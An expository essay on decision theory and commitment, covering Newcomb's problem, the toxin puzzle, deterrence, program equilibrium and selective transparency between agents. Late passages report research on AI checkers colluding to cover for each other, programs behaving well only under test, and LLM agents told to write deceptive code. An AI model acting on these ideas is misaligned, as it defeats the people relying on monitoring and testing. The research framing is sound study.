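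One possible default is what the threatener would do if she were only pursuing her own interests. A bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying the mortgage is recovering its money, so by this test it makes no threat. A state that imprisons burglars at great expense may be making a threat, and a burglar who refused all threats would ignore the law. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency would count as extortion of anyone who would not otherwise help, though most people are better off with such a law. The essay suggests that people regard retaliation as more legitimate than extortion mainly because its existence tends to benefit most agents, while extortion harms most of them.

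This difficulty affects the retaliator in the deterrence model. It loses a further 300 by punishing an attack, so its policy is a threat by the test of self-interest. An attacker that refused to give in to threats would attack anyway, and the defender would lose 400 and the attacker 150. Each could claim to be following a policy of never giving in to the other. The defender might reply that it is only responding to the attack, but an attacker that thinks the disputed territory is rightfully its own will not accept that the attack was the original offence. A Predictor could forecast that both would stand firm, but they could not learn from that forecast what the default was.

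## Changing the decision procedure before and after the prediction

Taking one box, retaliating and refusing threats are all beneficial because the other side foresees them. An agent with a less beneficial policy may therefore want to change it, but how much she gains depends on when she does. In Newcomb's problem, the deadline is when the Predictor stops gathering information about her, because an earlier change shows up in that information. The Predictor may also foresee a later change if the causes were already present when it examined her, but not if the change depends on something it had no way of knowing.

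The table shows what an agent can expect from a Predictor that is right about her final choice 99 percent of the time, unless she makes a change it could not foresee.

| Disposition when examined | Final choice | Later change | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | None | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | None | $11,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Foreseen | $11,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Unforeseen | $991,000 |
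| Both boxes | One box | Foreseen | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Unforeseen | $10,000 |

### Before the examination

By her own theory, a causal decision theorist who knows that a Predictor will examine her tomorrow should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer today, because the change would cause a different prediction and raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. But the change has to last. If she merely resolves to take one box, she will again have reason to take both once they are in front of her, and the Predictor will have foreseen this.

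She needs what philosophers call binding, which Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without weighing anything. He thinks it uncontroversial that anyone who can bind herself to one box before the prediction should do so. On his view, though, she decides only to bind herself, and when she later takes one box she is executing the plan rather than making a decision.

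An evidential decision theorist already takes one box in the standard problem, so she doesn't need to bind herself. She does need to bind herself if both boxes are transparent. Once she can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so she should take both boxes, and a Predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. A functional decision theorist takes one box in both versions, so she would want to bind herself only if she doubted that she would follow her theory.

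### After the examination

If a causal decision theorist has not bound herself to taking one box before the prediction, then by her theory she has no reason to do so afterward, because it would cost her $1,000 and change nothing in the opaque box.

The agent might hope to be a sincere one-boxer during the examination and switch to two-boxing afterwards. If the Predictor foresees the switch, she can expect only $11,000. That figure is the same under all three theories, but they differ on what she should do after the examination. According to causal decision theory, she should switch, since that adds $1,000 whatever the box contains. According to evidential decision theory, she should not, because a decision to switch would be evidence that the Predictor had foreseen it. She should not switch according to functional decision theory either, because the decision to switch is another output of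 the reasoning that the Predictor modelled, so she should expect the box to be empty if she switches.

Suppose a stranger the Predictor knew nothing about walks in after the examination and gives her a new argument for taking both boxes. If the forecast did not depend at all on how she would respond, all three theories recommend taking both, because her response is no evidence about the contents and the Predictor did not model the reasoning behind it. A one-boxer who changes her mind at this point gains $1,000.

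She will rarely know that she is in this position. Even if the Predictor had no idea the stranger was coming, it could have worked out that she would give way to a good argument and estimated how likely that was. She also has little to gain, because nearly all the money depends on what the Predictor could find out when it examined her.

### The part of an agent that a Predictor cannot foresee

Nate Soares and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have discussed how much a Predictor needs to know about an agent. Soares imagines a Predictor called Omicron, who cannot foresee what picture a person would draw but easily foresees whether she will take one box or two. He thinks the second forecast depends only on her decision algorithm, the small part of her thinking that settles such simple problems, so she can be entirely predictable in this choice even if she is unpredictable in most other ways.

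Carlsmith replied that he identifies with his whole self, and that being able to control a squid-like creature ten light years away because it ran the same algorithm would feel like magic to him. Soares answered that neither would control the other. When two people in a room work out the same simple game, the same calculation determines what both of them do. But if someone offered them a bonus for drawing identical pictures, they would probably fail, because the details of their personalities would affect what they drew.

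Soares concedes that people who are torn over Newcomb's problem are harder to predict, because their choice may depend on quirks of personality or on the last argument they heard. Suppose Omicron knows how causal and functional decision theorists choose but cannot tell which theory a wavering agent will adopt. Its forecast then doesn't depend on which theory she adopts, so she has no incentive to become someone who takes one box against Omicron. An agent profits from functional decision theory only if the Predictor can detect or foresee her use of it.

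The two also discussed an agent who already knows the forecast. Parfit's traveller has reached the city, so she knows that the driver judged her honest. Soares treats a driver who is right 99 percent of the time as one who reasons correctly 98 percent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. If the driver tossed a coin, everyone agrees that she should keep her money. If he reasoned correctly, a traveller who keeps her money would never have reached the city, so Soares compares paying with dying in the desert.

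Carlsmith suggested that since the hitchhiker is already in the city, refusing to pay might only show that the driver's judgement had not depended on her. Soares objected that this treats the driver's reliability as something she controls. An agent who reasoned this way would also expect to die in the desert on any future trip, and would pay beforehand to change how they reason.

### Becoming a one-boxer for future predictions only

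A causal decision theorist who can rewrite her decision procedure will not turn herself into a functional decision theorist. Suppose one Predictor examined her on Monday, another will examine her on Wednesday, and she can rewrite her procedure on Tuesday. She should make herself take one box from Wednesday's Predictor, because that will cause it to put in the million. Nothing she does on Tuesday can affect what Monday's Predictor learned, so taking only one box from it would lose her $1,000. She therefore writes an exception into her new procedure and still takes both boxes from Monday's Predictor.

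If Monday's Predictor foresaw the exception, she can expect $11,000 from Monday's boxes and $990,000 from Wednesday's, or $1,001,000 in all. Agents who leave the exception out can expect $1,980,000. She can accept both figures and still deny that leaving the exception out would have put anything in Monday's box. An evidential or functional decision theorist would leave it out, for the same reasons they take one box in the original problem.

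### The toxin puzzle

So far we have assumed that the agent can change herself at will. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) gives a reason to doubt that she can. A billionaire offers her a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by ten that morning. She can keep it without drinking the toxin.

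She first thinks of intending to drink the toxin and then changing her mind. But if that is her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink it. Her son suggests hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, which would give her an excellent reason to drink. The contract forbids such incentives, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. She then looks for a correlation like the one in Newcomb's problem, hoping to learn that earlier winners were the people who drank. In one version of the story, she discovers that past winners drank less often than past losers, so even evidential decision theory gives her no reason to drink.

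Kavka concludes that she cannot form the intention, or can form it only with extreme difficulty. He regards an intention as a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. The million gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. Kavka thinks that reasons for action constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs, and people cannot believe something just because believing it would benefit them.

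Unlike Newcomb's Predictor, who rewards a choice, the billionaire rewards an intention, so someone who sincerely intended to drink and then unexpectedly changed her mind would keep the million. If the scanner instead forecast whether she would drink, this would be Newcomb's problem with a day's illness in place of the $1,000. The puzzle is therefore a serious obstacle for a causal decision theorist who hopes to become a one-boxer by willpower. She expects to have a good reason to take both boxes, so she may need the sort of help that the billionaire's contract forbids.

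### Deterrent intentions

Kavka had earlier found the same difficulty in deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he considers a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. The intention would very likely prevent the attack. But if it failed, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

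Kavka argues that it would be right for the nation's leader to form this intention, although it would be wrong to carry it out. This contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He replies that a deterrent intention influences other people whether or not anyone acts on it. When it succeeds, it prevents the situation in which someone would have to act on it.

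But a leader who is both rational and good cannot form the intention to retaliate. If he doesn't accept the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating, he isn't good, and if he accepts them but is disposed to retaliate anyway, he isn't rational. A vengeful leader can form the intention. Kavka infers that a good leader in this position ought to try to corrupt himself, perhaps through re-education that would give him worse values, and can bluff in the meantime in case this fails. A leader who is already corrupt enough to retaliate might do wrong by reforming.

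David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, disagreed and sided with Kavka. He pointed out that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, so one can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction, though he thought it sad that the right action may cause the wrong one.

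Lewis also considers how a person could implant such an intention in himself. Muttering "I shall" is not enough, and the person would have to give himself a desire to retaliate. One could then argue that retaliating would be rational, since it would satisfy that desire. Lewis accepts this only in a minimal sense, because the desire would clash with everything else the person wanted. He would call the crews in the missile fields benefactors for forming such an intention, if their country really depended on it, and fiends for being ready to act on it, and he sees no need for an overall verdict. He also doubts that the paradox has anything to do with the nuclear deterrence his country actually practised.

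### Carrying out a rational plan

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends a more limited version of his view. A farmer whose crops ripen next week would like help from a neighbour whose crops ripen a week later. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the help once he has received it. If he always chooses what is best from the time of each choice onward, he knows he won't return it, so he cannot sincerely say that he will, and he harvests alone.

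Gauthier concludes that the farmer is reasoning badly. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, through the actions it makes possible as well as those it recommends. An agent should therefore keep a commitment if she expects to end up better off by keeping it than if she had never made it. By this test, she should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Likewise, an agent who commits herself to taking one box before the prediction should still take only one box afterwards.

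He points out that critics who find drinking the toxin mad would accept a more unpleasant arrangement. If the billionaire allowed it, they would let someone tie them to a couch overnight with a tube in their mouth, set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. Making up their minds to drink would spare them the miserable night. The critics can answer that this shows only that it would be better to be able to make up one's mind, not that a person who is free in the morning, with the money already in the bank, has a reason to drink.

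Gauthier considers an objector who says much the same, and who he thinks might be Derek Parfit. The objector holds that returning the neighbour's help is irrational, but that it may be rational for the farmer to make himself irrational by coming to believe otherwise. This belief would be useful but false, and in the same way, an action can be irrational even if it results from a useful way of thinking.

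Gauthier grants that this position is consistent, but he rejects it because it makes rational deliberation defeat its own purpose. He also denies that single actions have to meet a standard independent of good deliberation, in the way that beliefs have to be true. Parfit's side can reply that there is such a standard, namely whether the action makes things go better from then on. The dispute matters little to a Predictor, because a farmer who has talked himself into returning favours is as good a person to help as one who returns them on Gauthier's principles.

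Threats are harder for Gauthier's theory. If a defender threatens to retaliate and the attacker attacks anyway, retaliating leaves the defender worse off than if it had made no threat. Gauthier therefore withdraws his 1984 defence of deterrence, though he allows an agent to carry out a failed threat if the threat is part of a policy that has made the agent better off overall. The more retaliation hurts the defender, the more attacks the policy has to deter for each one it fails to deter, as with fighting for a reputation.

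Gauthier's later theory excludes "apocalyptic" threats altogether, because no policy could make up for the disaster of carrying one out. An agent who knows this cannot sincerely make such a threat, even if it would almost certainly succeed, and a Predictor would see that she would not retaliate. The theory therefore leaves a rational defender exposed in the kind of case that worried Kavka, in which retaliation would be ruinous and a bluff would fail.

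### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Few people bind themselves in advance, because they don't know which Predictors they will meet. The philosopher Christopher Meacham has considered a theory on which an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act, even if she never did. On this theory, someone who first hears of the Predictor when the boxes are already in front of her should take one box. Schwarz groups Meacham's theory with functional decision theory, and mentions that another philosopher, Wolfgang Spohn, would have everyone bind themselves to one-boxing now, in case they ever face Newcomb's problem.

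Functional decision theorists claim their agents do not need to bind themselves, since they already choose as they would have wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" dilemma, meaning one whose outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in it.

Schwarz doubts that a one-boxing disposition is generally profitable. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if it finds that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone who meets this demon should take both boxes. Committed one-boxers leave with $1,000, and two-boxers with $1,001,000. If both kinds of Predictor were perfect, a one-boxer would get $999,000 more than a two-boxer in the original problem and $1,000,000 less in this one. Being a one-boxer would therefore be profitable only if the agent expected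 more than about 50.03 percent of her encounters to be of the original kind.

One of Schwarz's readers replied that the original kind of situation is far more common, because people constantly judge others' characters to decide whether to trust them, while demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. Schwarz agrees that the original kind may be common if people want only money or pleasure, but adds that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another.

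Functional decision theorists can call Newcomb's Revenge unfair because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different dilemma. Schwarz answers that a causal decision theorist could also call the original problem unfair, because its payoff depends on the contents of a box, which the agent cannot control. He sees no neutral definition of fairness on which functional decision theory always does better.

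His more basic objection is that doing well as a certain type of agent is different from choosing rationally. An engineer building an agent to prosper over its lifetime should consider which situations the design would lead it into. It counts in a design's favour, for example, if blackmailers would leave the agent alone. But a person who has already received a blackmail demand is not choosing a design. In any given situation, he argues, a selfish causal decision theorist generally does better than a selfish functional one. The engineer could also build an agent that cares about others. If two prisoners care as much about each other's sentences as about their own, both will keep silent without any new theory of choice.

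Schwarz adds a case in which functional decision theory does badly even by the engineer's standard. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist at all. He has reason to think that his father followed functional decision theory and faced the same choice. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it advises him to have them. A causal decision theorist in his place would remain childless and lead a better life. The theory's advice depends on how the same advice would have affected his father's choice, and not only on which disposition would be best for the man himself.

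### A theory of commitment

A recent proposal uses Schwarz's distinction to try to end the dispute. On this view, functional decision theorists have really been developing a theory of commitment. Decision theory is about which choices are rational, while a theory of commitment is about how an agent should bind her future self, even if she then has to choose irrationally. Everyone agrees that committing oneself before a forecast can be beneficial. So an agent should commit herself, as soon as possible, to doing whatever she would have benefited from committing to earlier. In practice, according to the proposal, she will then act like a functional decision theorist, without having to claim that she can change the past.

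The proposal applies this to a version of a problem by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent has to take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A Predictor that makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box if she saw the bomb. It would have left the left-hand box empty if it had predicted that she would take that one.

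Functional decision theory recommends taking the bomb, and many people regard this as a decisive objection to the theory. Under the proposal, one can agree that taking the bomb would be irrational. But someone planning ahead might well accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death to avoid hours of cleaning, and if she bound herself to that plan, she would have to take the bomb.

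This makes the advice easier to understand, but a causal decision theorist still has no reason to accept the whole commitment, because it also covers predictions made before she committed. She would want to exclude those, as she excluded Monday's Predictor. The proposal's answer is that hardly anyone has ever had a Predictor study them closely enough for this to matter.

The toxin puzzle raises a further doubt about whether a person can commit herself just by deciding to. The proposal compares this to telling oneself in the evening to get up early, which often works. It leaves open, as an empirical question, whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a live bomb. A near-perfect Predictor would have filled the boxes according to whether it predicted that the agent would keep her commitment, whatever she had promised herself.

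## Revealing part of a procedure and hiding the rest

A near-perfect Predictor finds out whatever affects the choice it forecasts, whether or not the agent wants it to. Against opponents who know less, an agent may be able to choose which facts about her decision procedure to reveal. For example, she might want a business partner to know that she will keep her word, without telling him her bank password or how much pressure would make her give in.

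### Paying to inspect a robot

Kovařík and colleagues analyse a case in which Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 for an investment that will make a profit of $40,000. Bob sends a robot to act for him. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it defects, it keeps her money, so she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. If she walks out, neither gains nor loses anything. When Alice can't inspect the robot, Bob does best to send one that defects, so she walks out.

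Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn exactly what it will do. If Bob always sent a cooperative robot, she would save the fee and trust it blindly, which would tempt him to send one that defects. In equilibrium, both therefore randomise. Let δ be the probability that Bob sends a defecting robot. In thousands of dollars, Alice can expect

blind trust: 20(1 − δ) − 100δ,

simulation: 20(1 − δ) − 2,

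because she walks out whenever the simulation shows that the robot will defect. These are equal when δ is 0.02. Bob, for his part, is indifferent between the two robots when Alice trusts blindly 20 percent of the time, since a defecting robot then earns him 0.2 × $100,000, the same $20,000 as a cooperative one. On average, Alice makes $17,600 and Bob makes $20,000. Without the simulation, they would have made nothing.

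The result changes if the robot uses a random device that Alice cannot predict, so that the simulation reveals only its odds. Bob could replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and Alice would still trust it. If the robot cooperates with probability *c*, trusting it is worthwhile as long as

20*c* − 100(1 − *c*) ≥ 0,

so *c* can be as low as 100/120, just over 83.3 percent. Alice would need 85 percent to recover her fee as well, but she has already paid it when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob can ignore it. At 83.3 percent, he makes about $33,300 on average if she trusts the robot, compared with $20,000 from a robot that always cooperates.

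But at those odds, Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot, so she has no reason to pay for the simulation. If she doesn't simulate the robot, Bob will send one that defects, so she walks out. The unpredictable coin therefore harms Bob, though it would protect a player in matching pennies. He would be better off if he could prove that his robot had no such coin.

### Trusting a little

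Alice has a way out if she can also trust the robot partially. Suppose she can register the business in a place with higher taxes and safer banks. She and Bob then gain only $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, but it can steal only $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted it fully or partially.

After simulating the robot, Alice prefers full trust to partial trust if

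20*c* − 100(1 − *c*) ≥ 10*c* − 25(1 − *c*),

which means that *c* must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. Bob now has a reason not to go lower, because Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At 88.2 percent, trusting the robot is worth about $5,900 to her, which more than covers the fee.

In the new equilibrium, Bob usually sends this robot but occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes trusts it partially without simulating it. The table gives the average results, calculated from the payoffs above.

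| What Alice can do | Robots Bob sends | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust fully or walk out | Always defects | $0 | $0 |
| Also pay to learn the robot's action | Cooperates 98 percent of the time | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| Pay to learn only the robot's odds | Irrelevant, since she walks out | $0 | $0 |
| Pay to learn the odds, with partial trust available | One that cooperates 88.2 percent of the time (92 percent of cases) or one that always defects (8 percent) | $3,400 | $17,200 |

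Partial trust helps because it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk. She risks $25,000 to gain $10,000, whereas with full trust she risks $100,000 to gain $20,000. For this to work, Bob has to reveal his odds while Alice hides from the robot how far she trusts it. If the robot could see that she had trusted it only partially, Bob could program it to defect whenever she did, and partial trust would no longer be a useful alternative. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds cannot produce a new equilibrium that is better for both sides if the robot observes Alice's choice before it acts, assuming it never picks a response when another would be better for both.

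### When the agent needs some privacy

Letting Alice learn the robot's exact action helped both players in the first version of the game, but it can also destroy cooperation. Suppose Bob has to keep his profits in an account protected by a password. If Alice's simulation reveals everything the robot will do, it also reveals the password, and she can empty the account. Bob foresees this and refuses to do business with her. If the simulation reveals only the probability of each action, the robot can pick a password at random. Alice can then check how likely the robot is to cooperate without learning the password.

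Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to prove that in some games, learning the odds makes both players better off but learning the exact action does not. They start from the game with partial trust, add the password, and let Bob refuse to take part. When Alice can learn exact actions, the only equilibrium is for Bob to refuse, which in their construction is worse for both players than Alice walking out. When she can learn only the odds, she and Bob can do business profitably.

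The best amount of information for Alice to have therefore depends on what Bob needs to protect. Deciding whether learning the odds can help is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large games.

### Programs that read each other

Alice inspects Bob's robot without being inspected herself, whereas in the games that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

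Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both then cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. But this program is brittle, because it would defect against an equally cooperative program with one extra blank line.

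A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this program will cooperate if they search for long enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that the two copies cooperate. If P has a proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, so P is true. The programs' own proof system can establish this conditional, so it can also prove P. As long as that system proves only true statements, no opponent can get the programs to cooperate while it defects.

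Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that revealing their code lets AI agents make commitments that people cannot. But Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can work out from the code how every possible program will behave. A program that relies on proofs may therefore defect against a trustworthy opponent whose code is too hard to analyse.

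Handing over the code also reveals more than the other side needs. A program that looks for a proof of cooperation only has to establish that the other program will cooperate, but anyone who has the code can also study how its owner responds to threats.

### Seeing through an opponent, but not clearly

Most people know something about each other's intentions, but not everything. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop the usual assumption that a player can change her strategy without affecting what the others do. A translucent player may believe that if she changed her strategy, the other player would notice and change his too. Halpern and Pass show that such players can sometimes reach much better outcomes than opaque ones. They also work out what translucent players can do if everyone believes that the others would stay rational even after someone changed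 strategy. A player with this belief cannot rely on others to respond irrationally.

Capraro and Halpern apply the idea to social dilemmas in *Translucent Players* (2016). In one of their examples, a player believes that the other would detect a change of strategy with probability α and respond by changing his own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose that both players intend to cooperate and that either would defect if he caught the other planning to defect. A player who switches to defection then gets 0 if the other notices and 3 if he does not. Cooperating is at least as good if

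2 ≥ 3(1 − α),

so α only has to be one-third. Even quite poor concealment can therefore be enough to keep both players honest, provided that nobody raises false alarms and that detection comes early enough for the other player to react.

In Duclaux and colleagues' more general model, each program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of programs the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each. At one extreme, the belief identifies the opponent's program with certainty, as in Tennenholtz's games. At the other, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so the players are playing the ordinary game.

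Between these extremes, what a player reveals matters more than how much. Suppose she publishes her whole program except for the last line, which can overrule everything before it. She can still switch from cooperation to defection without her opponent noticing. Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation. They prove that if both players can always make such switches, the equilibria in which nobody randomises lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect, so revealing part of their programs doesn't help them. Conversely, a player should be able to hide any part of the code that doesn't affect whether she cooperates, as Bob hides his password.

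Testing a program has the same weakness as reading part of it. If an opponent runs the program on a few sample inputs, its owner can make it behave well on those and badly on others. The tests deter the owner from doing this only if the program cannot distinguish a real encounter from a test.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information cooperation requires in a small set of eight programs. Each program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. This threshold is its caution. Transparency is the share of a program's uncertainty about which of the eight it faces that the information removes, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. Programs are hard to tell apart when they behave alike in one version, and when their code is similar in the other.

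At a caution of 0.5, an equilibrium with full cooperation first appeared at a transparency of 0.14 when the information was about behaviour and 0.07 when it was about code. Greater caution raised both thresholds, and at a caution of 1 they reached 1, because a program that requires certainty needs full information about its opponent.

The change at the threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation became possible at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they kept cycling.

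These figures depend on which eight programs compete and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, which is about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The exact numbers are therefore less informative than the general pattern, which is that less cautious programs can cooperate while much about them stays hidden.

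Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger among AI systems whose job is to check one another, because cooperating would mean covering up for each other. People who rely on the checks may be safer if the systems know less about one another.

### Proving one fact about secret code

With cryptography, someone can reveal a single fact about a program and keep the rest secret. Suppose Bob wants to show Alice that his robot is trustworthy without letting her read its code. One proposal uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone run a computation on encrypted data without decrypting it.

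1. Bob encrypts the robot's code with a key that only he has and sends it to Alice.
2. Alice runs a checking program on the encrypted code. The program produces a 1 if the robot is trustworthy and a 0 if it is not, and adds Alice's digital signature. Because the result is still encrypted, she cannot read it yet.
3. Bob decrypts the result, makes sure that it contains only the answer and a signature, and sends it back.
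4. Alice recognises her own signature, which Bob could not have forged, so she knows that the answer came from her program.

Bob can see that Alice learns only a 0 or a 1, but he can't see what question it answers. She may have replaced the check for trustworthiness with one for whether the robot would pay $100 under a threat of $1,000 in damage. If she is considering that threat, she needs no other information. If Bob lets her repeat the procedure ten times, she can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible thresholds at which the robot would give in, by halving the range each time.

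Bob could avoid this by running the check himself. He and Alice would first agree on the checking program. Bob would then publish a kind of digital fingerprint that ties him to one version of the code, and give Alice a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince her that this version passes without revealing anything else about it. But Bob would know what the program checks for, so he may be able to write a robot that passes and misbehaves in some way the program doesn't cover. Alice also needs some assurance that the robot she meets runs the code that passed the check.

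Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a different arrangement. Copies of both parties read each other's code inside a sealed computer, which then erases everything except a very short report from each copy, such as "sign the contract" or "do not sign". Alice could misuse this too, by agreeing with her copy beforehand that "sign" means Bob gives in to threats. Both parties also have to trust whoever runs the computer.

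An agent might instead reveal selected parts of her record. Suppose the results of past games are public, but each player appears under a new code name in each game. If she can prove to a chosen partner that a code name was hers, she can show him, and no one else, that she cooperated in that game. She will leave out the games in which she defected. As with Grossman's apples, a partner who knows how many games she has played can assume the worst about the ones she doesn't mention.

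Sometimes the secret is a fact about the world that the other side could exploit. Japan in 1904 could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing its plan of attack. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend program equilibrium to agents with private information, who can commit to disclosing it only if the other side's commitments meet certain conditions. A government could then release evidence of its strength only to a program that would use it to negotiate a settlement and not to prepare for the attack. They give conditions under which such agents can avoid the losses that private information would otherwise cause. Governments are not programs, however, and Russia could hardly have proved that it would not use the evidence to prepare.

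### Language models that read each other's programs

Proofs about code are laborious, so Lin and colleagues propose that agents use large language models to estimate what a program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well such models can do this. They gave twelve language models the code for 239 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies from a public library. They asked each model to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then compared the predictions with the results of running the code.

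To find out whether the models were relying on descriptive names, they also removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In a third version, they scrambled every name in the code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. They prompted all six to think step by step except o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length by default.

| Model | Original code | Comments and strategy names removed | All names scrambled |
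|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

Scrambling the names was a poor disguise, lowering the best models' accuracy by only a few percentage points. Reasoning mattered more, and without the instruction to think step by step, Mistral Small got only 40.2 percent of the original programs right. The models did worse on strategies that use chance, though some of those errors were unavoidable because the right answer depended on the random draws. Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure of any Predictor if most of the strategies behave the same way.

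In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game in which players score a point for collecting a coin of their own colour and lose two when the opponent takes one of theirs. Each program could read the opponent's code while it played. After each match, the agents saw the result and the opponent's program, then wrote new programs for the next match. Each pairing had ten runs of ten matches.

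Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents three goals. Some had to maximise their score, some (the cooperative agents) had to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some (the deceptive agents) were told to deceive whenever it helped. The researchers used another language model to judge the programs, and by its ratings only the deceptive agents often used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. Even so, these agents did not do much better than their opponents. All three kinds scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

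The agents' programs also inspected the opponent's code much less after the first match. In later matches, the agents mostly adapted to what the opponent had done before, and only 9.9 percent of their programs showed no connection to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple programs similar to "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Such programs can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if nobody reads any code.

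Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful ones multiplied. In the grid game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Every program was fully visible to its opponent, so the experiment cannot show how much this openness protected the cooperative agents, or whether the deceptive ones would have gained more by hiding their code.
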